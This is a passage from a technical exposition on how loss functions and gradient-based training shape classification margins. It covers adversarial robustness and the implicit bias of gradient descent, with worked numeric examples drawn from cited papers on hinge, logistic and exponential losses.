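Consistency applies only near the minimum of the loss. Farther away, a classifier with more adversarial errors can have the lower loss, even on separable data. Suppose classifier A gives all 100 points a worst-case score margin of 0.01, while classifier B gives two points a margin of 1 and the other 98 a margin of 0. A has no adversarial errors and an average loss of 0.99. B has 98 errors (counting a score of zero as wrong) but a lower average loss of 0.98. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that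 only a loss that amounts to counting errors, up to scaling and a constant for each label, always ranks classifiers by their robust error. Multiplying A's scores by 100 brings its loss to zero, so further training removes the problem in this example, but comparing half-trained classifiers by their loss can still rank them wrongly.

### The best boundary under attack

When the labels are noisy, the best boundary under attack can differ from the best one for ordinary accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show how the shape of the boundary enters. Let the excess error be the amount by which an error rate exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error. For any classifier and any distribution, take the sum of

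- the ordinary excess error, and
- the share of inputs from which a perturbation of size r can change the prediction.

The adversarial excess error is between half this sum and the full sum. If the ordinary excess error is 1% and 5% of inputs lie within reach of the boundary, the sum is 6%, so the adversarial excess error is between 3% and 6%.

A classifier can lower the second part by giving up small regions. Suppose the more likely label changes within an interval of width h, and its probability moves away from ½ at a steady rate. Keeping a boundary there exposes inputs within about r of it. Removing the boundary means predicting the less likely label on part of the interval, which adds about h² to the loss. Removal therefore gives a lower loss when h is below roughly √r. For r = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.1, ten times the size of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues show that for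 some distributions with many such intervals, every classifier incurs an additional loss of order r^0.75, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Training to zero adversarial hinge loss rules out this kind of smoothing. If a training point in a small region has the less common label, zero loss requires the classifier to predict that label throughout the ball of radius ε around the point.

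### Adversarial training of neural networks

For a neural network, the worst perturbation has no simple formula, because a change in the input can switch neurons on or off. In practice, training searches for a bad perturbation by taking a few gradient steps on the input. The search can miss the worst one, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the adversarial loss, and a measured loss of zero does not prove that the margin exceeds ε.

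Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, obtain an upper bound for two-layer ReLU networks. On a fixed training set, each neuron is on for some points and off for others, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Within one pattern the neuron's output is linear in its weights. Earlier work by Pilanci and Ergen used this to rewrite ordinary training with weight decay as a convex problem, which has no false minima, for networks that are wide enough. Bai and colleagues add the constraint that no allowed perturbation may change a neuron's pattern. Around each training point xₖ, the network is then a linear classifier with some weight vector uₖ, and for changes of up to ε in every coordinate its loss is

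max(0, 1 − yₖ(uₖ·xₖ) + ε‖uₖ‖),

with the sum of absolute values as the norm. This is the linear closed form again, with different weights at each point.

The constraint excludes networks whose neurons switch under an allowed perturbation of a training point, so the convex problem gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. But a solution with zero hinge loss has a proven margin above ε at every training point. The obstacle is the problem's size, since the known bound on the number of patterns is about 4 × 10²⁵ for 1,000 points in ten dimensions, even without perturbations. Bai and colleagues therefore sample a random subset of patterns, which makes the problem manageable but loses the exact equivalence.

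Even exact minimization would not determine how the network classifies new inputs. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can correctly classify every point within slightly more than ε of the training points, misclassify almost everything else, and still have zero adversarial hinge loss. However, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many networks have both an arbitrarily small adversarial training loss, for the hinge loss among others, and a low adversarial error on new data. They assume well-separated classes, clean enough labels and small perturbations. If the function to be learned is smooth enough, the network needs only slightly more parameters than there are training points.

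They construct these networks in their proof but don't show that training finds them. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which the adversarial error fell almost to zero on the training set but stayed near 50% on test images. The classes were far enough apart for a better result, because images from different classes differ by at least 0.42 in some pixel value and the attack could change each value by only 0.031.

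### Which minimizer adversarial training approaches

When some linear classifier without a constant term separates all the perturbed data, many choices of w have zero adversarial hinge loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent on the logistic loss at worst-case inputs in this setting, where each coordinate may change by up to ε. They prove that the direction of w converges to that of the shortest w, in Euclidean length, with zero adversarial hinge loss. Their proof allows any constant step size, whereas an earlier one needed step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of coordinates grows.

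Their example has the points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and ε = 0.25. The maximum-margin direction for the original points is about (0.89, 0.45), and changing each coordinate of the closer point by 0.42 is enough to reach its boundary. Adversarial training converges to the direction (1, 0), which raises the required change to 0.5. But the gap between the current direction and this limit shrinks slowly, at the rate ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps. If the gap equaled that formula exactly, it would be 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

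The loss can also be slow to fall. For any large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a single training point for which the loss is still above a fixed positive level after T steps, whatever the constant step size. Most coordinates of this point are smaller than ε, so their best weights are zero. The term ε‖w‖ has a kink at zero, which makes these weights jump back and forth across it, and together they keep the loss high. The construction is artificial, since even T = 100 requires 1.6 billion coordinates. Their theorem covers only the logistic loss, but the adversarial hinge loss contains the same term. Much less is known about how fast networks converge. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that, even for ordinary training, the main quantitative results on convergence to the maximum margin are for linear classifiers.

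## Where gradient training on the hinge loss stops

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a linear score w·x, a training point whose score margin is below 1 adds η·y·x to w in a step of size η. A point whose score margin is 1 or more has zero loss and does not change w. Once every score margin is at least 1, the gradient is zero and training stops permanently.

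On separable data, training therefore ends at the first minimizer it reaches. The starting weights, the step size and the order of the examples determine which minimizer that is. E and Wojtowytsch's worry matters in practice only if ordinary choices of these three can lead to a boundary close to the data.

### A start at (0, 10)

Gradient training can stop at a boundary with a small input margin if it starts from bad enough weights. Consider again the points (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and a score without a constant term. For both points y·x = (1, 0), so each step adds the step size η to the first weight and does not change the second. With η = 0.1, ten steps from (0, 10) lead to (1, 10). Both score margins are then exactly 1, the loss is zero, and the input margin is 1/√101, or about 0.1. Ten steps from (0, 0) lead to (1, 0), which has the best possible input margin of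 1.

A very large step would have helped here by accident. With η = 10, a single step overshoots to (10, 10), where the margin is 0.71. A loss that never reaches zero would also keep increasing the first weight.

A norm penalty removes the second weight instead. With (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the loss, each step also multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ. Nothing counteracts this shrinkage in the second weight, so that weight decays to zero. The hinge loss keeps the first weight near 1 as long as λ is below the threshold λ', which is 1 for these points. The second weight can decay slowly. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it takes about 4,600 steps to fall from 10 to 0.1, while the first weight gets close to 1 in about ten.

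Collobert and Bengio (2004), in *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, find the same slowness in general. Early in training, examples that don't belong in the final solution contribute to w, and only weight decay can remove their contribution. They estimate that this takes at least 1/(ηλ) single-example updates. With 10,000 examples, their most accurate settings had ηλ = 10⁻⁷, so the removal would take at least 1,000 passes through the data.

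### A guarantee of about half the best margin

Without any penalty, a start at zero already rules out the worst boundaries. Suppose that every input has length at most R and that the largest possible input margin is γ. Let w\* be the shortest weights with zero hinge loss, so that ‖w\*‖ = 1/γ. Training starts at w = 0 and visits one example at a time. If the example's score margin is below 1, the update adds η·y·x to w. After t updates, the weights wₜ satisfy the following:

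1. Each update raises w\*·w by η·y(w\*·x). This is at least η, because w\* gives every example a score margin of at least 1. So w\*·wₜ ≥ ηt.
2. Each update changes ‖w‖² by 2η·y(w·x) + η²‖x‖². The first term is below 2η, because the score margin was below 1, and the second is at most η²R². So ‖wₜ‖² ≤ ηt(2 + ηR²).
3. The product w\*·wₜ is at most ‖w\*‖‖wₜ‖ = ‖wₜ‖/γ. With the first two lines, this gives ηt ≤ √(ηt(2 + ηR²))/γ, and hence ηt ≤ (2 + ηR²)/γ².
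4. Putting this limit on ηt into the second line gives ‖wₜ‖ ≤ (2 + ηR²)/γ.

The third line limits the number of updates, so training must stop. When it does, every score margin is at least 1, every training point lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and therefore

input margin ≥ γ/(2 + ηR²).

For small steps this is about half the best margin. Many linear minimizers have a far smaller margin, but training from zero with small steps cannot end at any of them. The same argument works when each step uses the average gradient over all the data, with t replaced by the share of points with positive loss at each step, summed over all steps.

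The argument above is the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, except that the target score margin is 1 instead of 0. The perceptron stops updating its weights on an example as soon as the example's score margin is positive, so the final score margins can be arbitrarily small compared with ‖w‖. A target of 1 prevents this if the steps are small.

Krauth and Mézard had already proved a similar bound in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks* (1987). They kept the step fixed and trained until every score margin reached a target c, which guarantees at least 1/(2 + 1/c) of the best margin. When training starts at zero, multiplying the target by 10 has the same effect on the boundary as dividing the step by 10, so the two bounds agree. Collobert and Bengio derived the version with a step size for gradient descent on the hinge loss. They write the margin as 2/‖w‖,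 the width of the band between scores of −1 and 1, but the ratio to the best margin is the same.

### How much the step size and the start matter

In one example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have label +1. The weights w = (1, 0) give the largest margin, which is 1. If η = 1 and training visits (1, 1) first, one update gives w = (1, 1). Both score margins are then at least 1, so training stops with a margin of 0.71. If it visits (1, 0) first, it stops at w = (1, 0). If training alternates between the two points in very small steps, it stops near w = (1, 0.33), with a margin of 0.95.

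The effect grows with the length of the inputs. If (1, 10) replaces (1, 1), the unlucky order with η = 1 gives w = (1, 10) and a margin of 0.1, while η = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.995. This is why the bound multiplies η by R². For inputs of length 10, it guarantees a third of the best margin when η = 0.01, but only a twelfth when η = 0.1.

Another argument covers other starting points. If an example has a score margin below 1 under w and at least 1 under w\*, then a small enough step along y·x brings w closer to w\*. With very small steps, the final weights are therefore no farther from w\* than the starting weights w₀. This gives ‖w‖ ≤ 2/γ + ‖w₀‖, which guarantees a margin of at least γ/(2 + γ‖w₀‖). For the start at (0, 10), the guaranteed margin is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the actual margin is about 0.1. The starting weights lower the guarantee only slightly when ‖w₀‖ is small compared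 with 1/γ.

A constant term b weakens the guarantee. Collobert and Bengio treat b as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, which shrinks the bound by a further factor of about √(1 + R²). If the inputs have length up to R = 10, small steps guarantee only about a twentieth of the best margin. Centering the data on zero reduces R and improves the bound.

Reaching half the best margin constrains the direction of the boundary only loosely. Dohmatob (2020) shows in *Implicit bias of any algorithm* that if a linear classifier's margin falls short of the best by a fraction s, then w and w\*, both scaled to length 1, are at most 2√s apart. For s = ½ this is 1.41, the distance between two directions at a right angle. The bound can be sharpened because w\* is a nonnegative combination of the vectors y·x at the margin. The cosine of the angle between w and w\* is therefore at least the ratio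 of w's margin to the best margin, so a classifier with half the best margin can be off by up to 60 degrees.

All these margins are Euclidean. As in the earlier 784-pixel example, the guaranteed distance can be far smaller when a perturbation may change every coordinate. The choice of norm also matters when only a few coordinates change. Krauth and Mézard wanted a network of two-state neurons to recover a stored pattern from a copy with some wrong bits. A wrong bit changes one coordinate by 2, so the damage from a few wrong bits depends on the largest weight and not on the Euclidean length of w. In simulations with 40 random patterns and 80 neurons, a linear program that maximized the margin relative to the largest weight typically guaranteed recovery in one step from 3.3 wrong bits. A perceptron-type rule that aims at the Euclidean margin guaranteed it from only 1.7.

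Stopping early also keeps the weights short, since the second line of the proof limits ‖wₜ‖ after any number of updates. Collobert and Bengio use this to justify stopping early instead of adding a penalty. In their example with a few mislabeled points, the boundary did not fit those points after one pass but moved to fit them with longer training. However, some score margins are still below 1 before training ends, so short weights do not guarantee an input margin. When the weights start at (0, 10), stopping after one step of 0.1 leaves a margin of only 0.01.

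### From half the margin to all of it

Several changes to the procedure let hinge training approach the largest possible margin. One is to use the example with the lowest score margin for each update. Krauth and Mézard proved that the final margin then approaches the best one as the target c grows. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), this rule almost always picks (1, 0), so the second weight stays close to zero. Their proof bounds the relative error at order 1/√c, and in their simulations the error fell more like 1/c. Finding the lowest-margin example before every update takes a lot of computation when the training set is large.

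Molitor and colleagues use a penalty that shrinks during training, because a good fixed λ is hard to choose. A value above λ' leads to the wrong solution, a value far below it makes training slow, and λ' is usually unknown. Their algorithm works in rounds. Each round takes gradient steps on the penalized hinge loss and averages the weights it passes through. The next round starts from that average, with a smaller λ and a smaller step size. In the version they recommend, λ falls like 1/√s, where s is the round number, and the number of steps in a round grows like s².

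For the averaged weights to converge to w\*, they must approach the solution for the current λ, and that solution must approach w\*. The first is easier when λ is large, but the solution's distance from w\* is bounded by a constant times λ/λ'². With the recommended schedule, the weights' distance from w\* after k total steps shrinks at a rate close to k^(−1/6), as does the shortfall in the margin. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many steps. If λ' were known, a fixed penalty with suitable step sizes would achieve a rate of k^(−1/2).

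The constants in the theorem are also large. In Molitor and colleagues' small synthetic test set, w\* is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, and λ' is 0.5. After a million steps, the theorem's bound on the error is at least 1.9, which is more than the error of all-zero weights. In their experiment, however, the shrinking-penalty method approached the maximum margin much faster than gradient descent on the logistic loss with fixed steps. Stretching one coordinate of the data by a factor of 20 slowed gradient descent on the logistic loss considerably and the shrinking-penalty method only slightly.

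Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, replaces the penalty with a rising target. Under this "complete hinge loss", the target for every score margin starts at 0. Whenever all the margins exceed the current target, it rises by a fixed amount and training resumes, so the gradient never vanishes permanently.

Raising the target in stages can give a larger margin than setting a high target at the outset. When training on (1, 0) and (1, 1) starts from zero with very small steps and a fixed target of 10, it ends near (10, 3.3), and the margin is 0.95, the same as for a target of 1. If the target instead rises from 1 to 10 in steps of 1, training ends near (10, 0.98), and the margin is 0.995. In the later stages, (1, 1) starts out close to each new target, so nearly all the updates come from (1, 0), the point closest to the best boundary.

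The method also corrects for starting at (0, 10). The second weight stays at 10 while the first grows with the target, so at a target of 100 the weights are about (100, 10) and the margin is 0.995.

For linear classifiers on n separable points, Lizama proves that after t steps the margin is within a constant times n/t of the maximum margin. The theorem assumes that the points closest to the maximum-margin boundary span the whole input space and that the target rises by more than γη each time. The rate is much better than k^(−1/6), although the constant depends on the data.

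Lizama also trained neural networks this way. On MNIST, a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons reached a test error of 1.39%. The same network trained with cross-entropy reached 1.50% when each gradient was normalized and 1.80% when it was not. On CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network reached 8.86% with the complete hinge loss, 9.16% with ordinary cross-entropy, and 9.86% with cross-entropy and normalized gradients. For CIFAR-10, Lizama raised the target once the loss was small enough, rather than waiting for it to reach zero.

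These figures measure accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness to adversarial examples. They are modest evidence even about accuracy, because each is the lowest test error seen at any point during training, and the gap between 1.39% and 1.50% on MNIST's 10,000 test images is only 11 images. The comparison also omits the ordinary hinge loss, so the effect of the rising target cannot be separated from that of the hinge shape.

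### What carries over to neural networks

*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) extends the perceptron argument to two-layer networks with the leaky ReLU function, which outputs z for positive z and αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1. The outer weights are fixed, half positive and half negative, and only the inner weights are trained, one example at a time. If a linear classifier can separate the data, training reaches zero hinge loss after a bounded number of updates, even though the loss is not convex. The bound depends on ‖w\*‖, α and η, but not on the number of neurons.

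The limit on updates also bounds the error on new data. The trained network depends only on its starting weights and the examples that triggered an update. If M of the n training examples did so, the remaining n − M serve as a test set on which the network makes no mistakes, so its error rate on new inputs is at most of order M·log n/n. Some wide networks have zero loss on the same training data and terrible test accuracy, but training does not reach them. Brutzkus and colleagues trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons to tell 3 from 5 in MNIST, using 3,000 images. All of them reached zero loss and did well on the test images.

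Their theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't guarantee a margin, but its proof also bounds the size of the weights. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound as a separate theorem. For 2m neurons with outer weights of 1 and −1, small starting weights and small steps, the Euclidean norm of all the inner weights together is at most a constant times ‖w\*‖/(α√m) after training.

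An input margin follows from this. In the limit of very small steps and starting weights, the four lines above carry over almost unchanged. Compare the inner weights W with a network whose neurons all have weights w\* or −w\*, matching the signs of their outer weights. Each update raises the product of the two weight lists by at least 2mαη and raises ‖W‖² by at most 2η. The result is ‖W‖ ≤ √2‖w\*‖/(α√m). The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the lengths of its neurons' weights, which is at most √(2m)‖W‖, or 2‖w\*‖/α. Since every score margin is at least 1,

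input margin ≥ αγ/2.

For α = 1, the network is linear and the guarantee is again the half-margin bound. For α = 0.1, the guarantee is γ/20 at any network width.

Here γ is still the best margin of a *linear* boundary, and a curved boundary might have a much larger margin. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, for example, the best linear margin is smaller than the best curved one by a factor of order √k, where k is the number of clusters. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the fragile networks they describe.

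Wrong labels shrink γ further. Karhadkar and colleagues study a network that fits all its training labels, including a few that are flipped, on inputs of length about 1. They prove that its error rate on new, correctly labeled inputs can still be tiny if the inputs have enough coordinates and the true signal is strong enough. But their bound on ‖w\*‖ grows like the square root of the number of flipped labels, so the margin it guarantees shrinks at the same rate.

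For ordinary ReLU networks, α is zero and the bound no longer applies. A ReLU neuron that is off at a training point gets no gradient from that point, so training can stop before the loss reaches zero. Brutzkus and colleagues show that for every linearly separable data set, there are weights at which training stops with an average loss of at least ½. In one of their examples, the training set consists of d orthogonal points with the same label, and the starting weights are random. For d = 1,000, training gets stuck with at least 99% probability if at most 7 neurons have positive outer weights, and succeeds with at least 99% probability if 18 or more do.

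Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, add random noise during training to keep it from getting stuck, and prove that any two-layer ReLU network then reaches zero hinge loss on linearly separable data. According to *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (2023), the earlier convergence proofs all relied on leaky neurons, added noise or a modified loss. The paper studies plain gradient descent on data with some flipped labels to determine when the network still classifies new inputs correctly. However, reaching zero loss does not determine the boundary, and as of 2024 Karhadkar and colleagues knew of no result describing which minimizer hinge training of ReLU networks tends to reach.

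## Losses that never reach zero, and the margin they favour

Gradient descent on the hinge loss stops at the first minimizer it reaches. Starting from weights of (0, 10), it stopped with an input margin of only 0.1. Exponential-tail losses, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the score margin, have no such stopping point. E and Wojtowytsch regard this as an advantage because they find that such losses push training towards wide margins. This holds for linear classifiers in the limit, but the limit can be far beyond what any computer can reach, and which kind of margin widens depends on the training algorithm.

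### A loss without a minimizer

Suppose a score h classifies every training point correctly. Multiplying h by a factor k > 1 raises every score margin m and so lowers the exponential loss e^(−m) at every point. As k grows, the average loss tends to zero but stays positive, so no classifier minimizes it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, add that the gradient is never zero for a linear classifier on separable data. A small step along any weight vector w\* that separates the data lowers the loss at every training point, whatever the current weights are. With a small enough step size, the weights therefore grow without limit.

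The exponential loss can approach zero with any separating boundary, so comparing boundaries by their loss makes sense only for scores of the same size. With training points at −1 and +1, the score 10x has its boundary at 0 and an average loss of 0.000045. The score 100(x − 0.9) has a worse boundary, only 0.1 from the point at +1, but its average loss is 0.000023 because the score is steeper.

### The margin functional

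E and Wojtowytsch make this comparison by separating a score's size from its shape. Take scores h of size 1 in some norm, multiply each by k, and ask which has the lowest loss when k is large. If h has score margins m₁, …, mₙ, define

M(k) = −(1/k) · ln[(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ)) / n].

M(k) is the score margin that would produce the same average loss if every point had it before multiplication by k. A lower loss means a larger M(k).

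The sum in the brackets is at least its largest term, which belongs to the worst-classified point, and at most n times that term. If m is the smallest score margin, it follows that

m ≤ M(k) ≤ m + (ln n)/k.

As k grows, M(k) therefore tends to the smallest score margin. E and Wojtowytsch call the negative of this limit the margin functional of the loss, so minimizing the functional maximizes the smallest score margin.

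Losses that fall more slowly behave differently. For the power law m^(−β), with β > 0, the same calculation gives

M = [(m₁^(−β) + … + mₙ^(−β)) / n]^(−1/β),

which does not depend on k. This is a kind of average, and for β = 1 it is the harmonic mean. Recall the weight vectors A, with score margins of 1, 1 and 1, and B, with 0.9, 10 and 10:

| Loss | M for A | M for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
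| Exponential, k = 10 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Exponential, k = 100 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1/m, any k | 1 | 2.29 |

The exponential loss favours A once k exceeds about 11, while the loss 1/m always favours B. When β = 20, M for B is 0.95, so a steep enough power law also favours A.

The difference comes from the factor n. Dividing an exponential loss by n is equivalent to adding ln n to the score margin, which becomes negligible as scores grow. Dividing a power-law loss by n is equivalent to multiplying the score margin by n^(1/β), which matters equally at every scale. E and Wojtowytsch prove that any loss for which such constant factors become negligible, including the logistic loss, has the smallest score margin as its limit.

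On a whole distribution, the worst-classified input usually has probability zero. For the comparison to hold uniformly over all scores, E and Wojtowytsch require every ball of a given radius around a possible input to have at least a fixed positive probability. Scores of limited steepness change little within a small ball, so inputs near the worst one are classified almost as badly, and together they dominate the average loss.

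Suppose the size of h is its Barron norm, and let Q again be the smallest Barron norm with zero hinge loss. Among scores of norm 1, the smallest score margin can be at most 1/Q, and the smallest-norm hinge minimizer divided by Q attains this bound. So as the cap on the norm rises, minimizing an exponential-tail loss under that cap approaches the same score margin relative to the norm as choosing the smallest-norm hinge minimizer. The cap must be high, because with 60,000 training points ln n is about 11, and differences between scores must be large compared with 11 before the worst point alone decides the ranking.

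### Gradient descent on linear classifiers

Ordinary training has no explicit cap on the norm. Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent still finds the widest margin. They assume separable data, a score w·x without a constant term, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope falls like e^(−m). From any starting weights, the weights after t steps are

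w(t) = w\* ln t + ρ(t),

where w\* is now the shortest weight vector with zero hinge loss. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows at most like ln ln t. The direction of w(t) therefore tends to that of w\*, the hard-margin support vector machine.

The proof starts from the gradient of the exponential loss. Each step adds a multiple of e^(−m)·y·x for every training point, where m is the point's score margin. A point with a score margin of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than an equally long one with a score margin of 10. As the scores grow, only the points with the smallest score margin still matter, and the direction of w approaches that of a sum of nonnegative multiples of their vectors y·x. These conditions identify w\*. The logarithm appears because the smallest score margin, g, grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g), which gives g ≈ ln t.

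With a constant term b, training can converge to a boundary whose margin is smaller than the maximum. If b is the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the support vector machine minimizes only ‖w‖². For the points (3, 1) with label +1 and (1, 0) with label −1, the largest possible margin is 1.12, but training approaches w = (0.5, 1) and b = −1.5, up to scaling, which gives a margin of 0.89. Moving the origin to the midpoint between the two points removes the difference.

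Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied which other losses lead to the maximum margin. They found that, apart from some technical conditions, the slope of the loss must fall faster than every power of m. Their general theorem also assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and the gradient settle into fixed directions. It covers linear networks of any depth, which compute a linear score as a product of several weight matrices. Losses with power-law tails do not lead to the maximum margin, because points far from the boundary keep contributing.

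Suppose that 99 training points lie at (1, 1) and one at (1, 0), all with label +1. A loss that falls like 1/m leads to the direction (1, 0.96), which leaves the single point at distance 0.72 from the boundary. Under the exponential loss, however many points lie at (1, 1), the direction tends to (1, 0), which gives the largest possible margin of 1. This is one of the exceptional data sets in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, so the second weight keeps growing, but only like ln ln t.

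### How long the limit takes

The run that starts at (0, 10) shows how slow this convergence is. Both training points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have a score margin equal to the first weight, w₁. With very small steps on the exponential loss, w₁ grows at the rate e^(−w₁), so after time t it equals ln(1 + t). The second weight stays at 10, so the input margin is w₁/√(w₁² + 100).

| Time t | w₁ | Loss | Input margin |
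|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.81 |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 70 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.99 |

Training with the hinge loss ends in the first row. Training with the exponential loss continues and eventually outgrows the bad starting weight, but each further gain takes far longer than the last.

Soudry and colleagues show that this is typical. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/ln t. They suggest this is why classifiers often keep improving long after they fit every training label.

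Changing the tail of the loss does not speed up convergence much. Within a broad family of losses, Nacson and colleagues find that 1/ln t is the best possible rate for fixed step sizes and that exponential tails achieve it. A tail like e^(−m²) can slow convergence to 1/√(ln t).

Larger steps help far more. Nacson and colleagues divide each gradient by the current loss and use a step size of 1/√(t + 1), so the steps no longer shrink with the loss. For linear classifiers and the exponential loss, the margin gap then shrinks at least as fast as ln t/√t. In the run from (0, 10), the margin reaches 0.99 after about 1,300 of these steps.

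In experiments on neural networks, with step sizes tuned for each method, normalized gradients lowered test error from 1.91% to 1.4% on MNIST and from 9.90% to 6.93% on CIFAR-10. These errors were measured on unaltered images, so they do not show whether the input margins grew. Standard training with momentum and weight decay did better on CIFAR-10, with an error of 4.45%, which rose to 7.75% when both were removed.

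### What carries over to networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L, such as L-layer ReLU networks without bias terms. They track the normalized margin, which is the smallest score margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all weights. Scaling up the weights does not change this quantity.

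The normalized margin itself can fall for short periods, but a smoothed version cannot. For the exponential loss, the smoothed version is

ln(1/total loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

where the total loss is the sum over the training points. The numerator approximates the smallest score margin, for the same reason as in the margin functional. Once the total loss is small enough to guarantee that every training point is correctly classified, this ratio never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. For the logistic loss the threshold is ln 2. With 60,000 training points, the average loss must therefore be below about 0.00001 before the guarantee begins.

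Lyu and Li then prove that every limiting direction of θ is the direction of a stationary point of the smallest-norm problem for the parameter norm. The proof covers gradient flow on ReLU networks, but it requires smoother activations for gradient descent with discrete steps. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky later showed that gradient flow converges to a single direction for a broad class of such networks.

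A stationary point of the margin problem is always optimal for linear classifiers, but not necessarily for networks. Lyu and Li say it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent misses the largest normalized margin. Training on the logistic loss therefore guarantees less than finding the smallest-norm hinge minimizer, which solves the problem exactly. Vardi and colleagues' results on nearly orthogonal data show that even the exact solution can have a small input margin.

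A larger normalized margin gives some protection. For fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, it is a lower bound on the Euclidean input margin. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, far beyond ordinary training. With a fixed learning rate, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They observed a noticeable increase in Euclidean robustness on both training and test images.

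### Two neurons, two training points

Linear classifiers approach their maximum margin slowly because their weights grow slowly. In a network, the bias terms might still move the boundary quickly. Smorodinsky and colleagues rule this out for the two-neuron network described earlier, with training points at −1 and +1 and the score σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂). They show that the gap between its input margin and the best possible one shrinks only as 1/ln t, for any fixed step size up to 0.5.

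The mechanism is simple once each neuron is active at only one training point. The first neuron then responds only to the point at +1, and each step raises w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ never changes. For the second neuron, w₂ falls as much as b₂ rises, so w₂ + b₂ never changes. The boundary is at

x = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

As the two score margins become equal, the numerator approaches half the sum of the two constants, so the boundary moves closer to 0 only as the denominator slowly grows.

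Training can even make the boundary worse at first. With constants of zero, w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.2, the boundary starts at 0, its best position. But the point at −1 has a much smaller score margin than the point at +1, so the second neuron changes faster. With a step size of 0.05, the boundary moves to about 0.21 within some 600 steps. It is still at about 0.11 after a million steps, and would take around 10⁵⁷ steps to come within 0.01 of 0. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a range of similar starts, which random initialization produces with a fixed positive probability.

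They also ran 10,000 simulations with a common random initialization. In 2,368 of them, training classified both points correctly, which required w₁ to start positive and w₂ negative. All of these runs reached the state in which the two score margins grow together, most within a few hundred thousand steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to do better, because a larger network can contain such a pair of neurons. This is plausible but unproven. It is also unclear whether faster methods would solve the problem. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that very large steps can overshoot in a nonlinear network and switch ReLU neurons off permanently.

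### The loss or the algorithm?

Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2020 that gradient descent can find maximum-margin classifiers among very wide two-layer networks, if training converges to a limit. The margin is relative to the classifier's variation norm, which is closely related to the Barron norm. This result is usually attributed to the implicit bias of the training algorithm, but E and Wojtowytsch attribute it to the margin functional and write that gradient descent "merely follows the asymptotic energy landscape" of the loss. They grant that the match between gradient descent and the functional is far from trivial, since training changes individual weights while the functional depends on the function those weights compute.

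For linear classifiers, the choice of loss affects whether training leads to the maximum margin. An algorithm that reaches it with some losses generally does not with the hinge loss or power-law losses. Rosset and colleagues also derived the maximum margin from the tail of the loss and a vanishing penalty, without assuming any particular algorithm.

But the margin functional compares scores of equal size without specifying how to measure size. Rosset and colleagues fixed the measure by choosing a penalty. Without a penalty, the measure depends on the algorithm, so Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent.

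Steepest descent is a family of algorithms, one for each norm on the weights. Each step lowers the loss as fast as possible for its size, measured in that norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The largest absolute value gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

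*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's results to the whole family of steepest-descent algorithms, for infinitely small steps. The smallest score margin divided by the L-th power of the algorithm's own norm of θ rises. Any limiting direction of θ is the direction of a stationary point of the smallest-norm problem for that norm.

For a linear classifier, the choice of algorithm therefore decides which perturbations the boundary withstands. Take the earlier training points a = (2, 1, 1, …, 1) and −a, with 101 coordinates. Starting from zero, each algorithm reaches its final direction at the first step. The distances from each training point to the boundary, in three norms, are:

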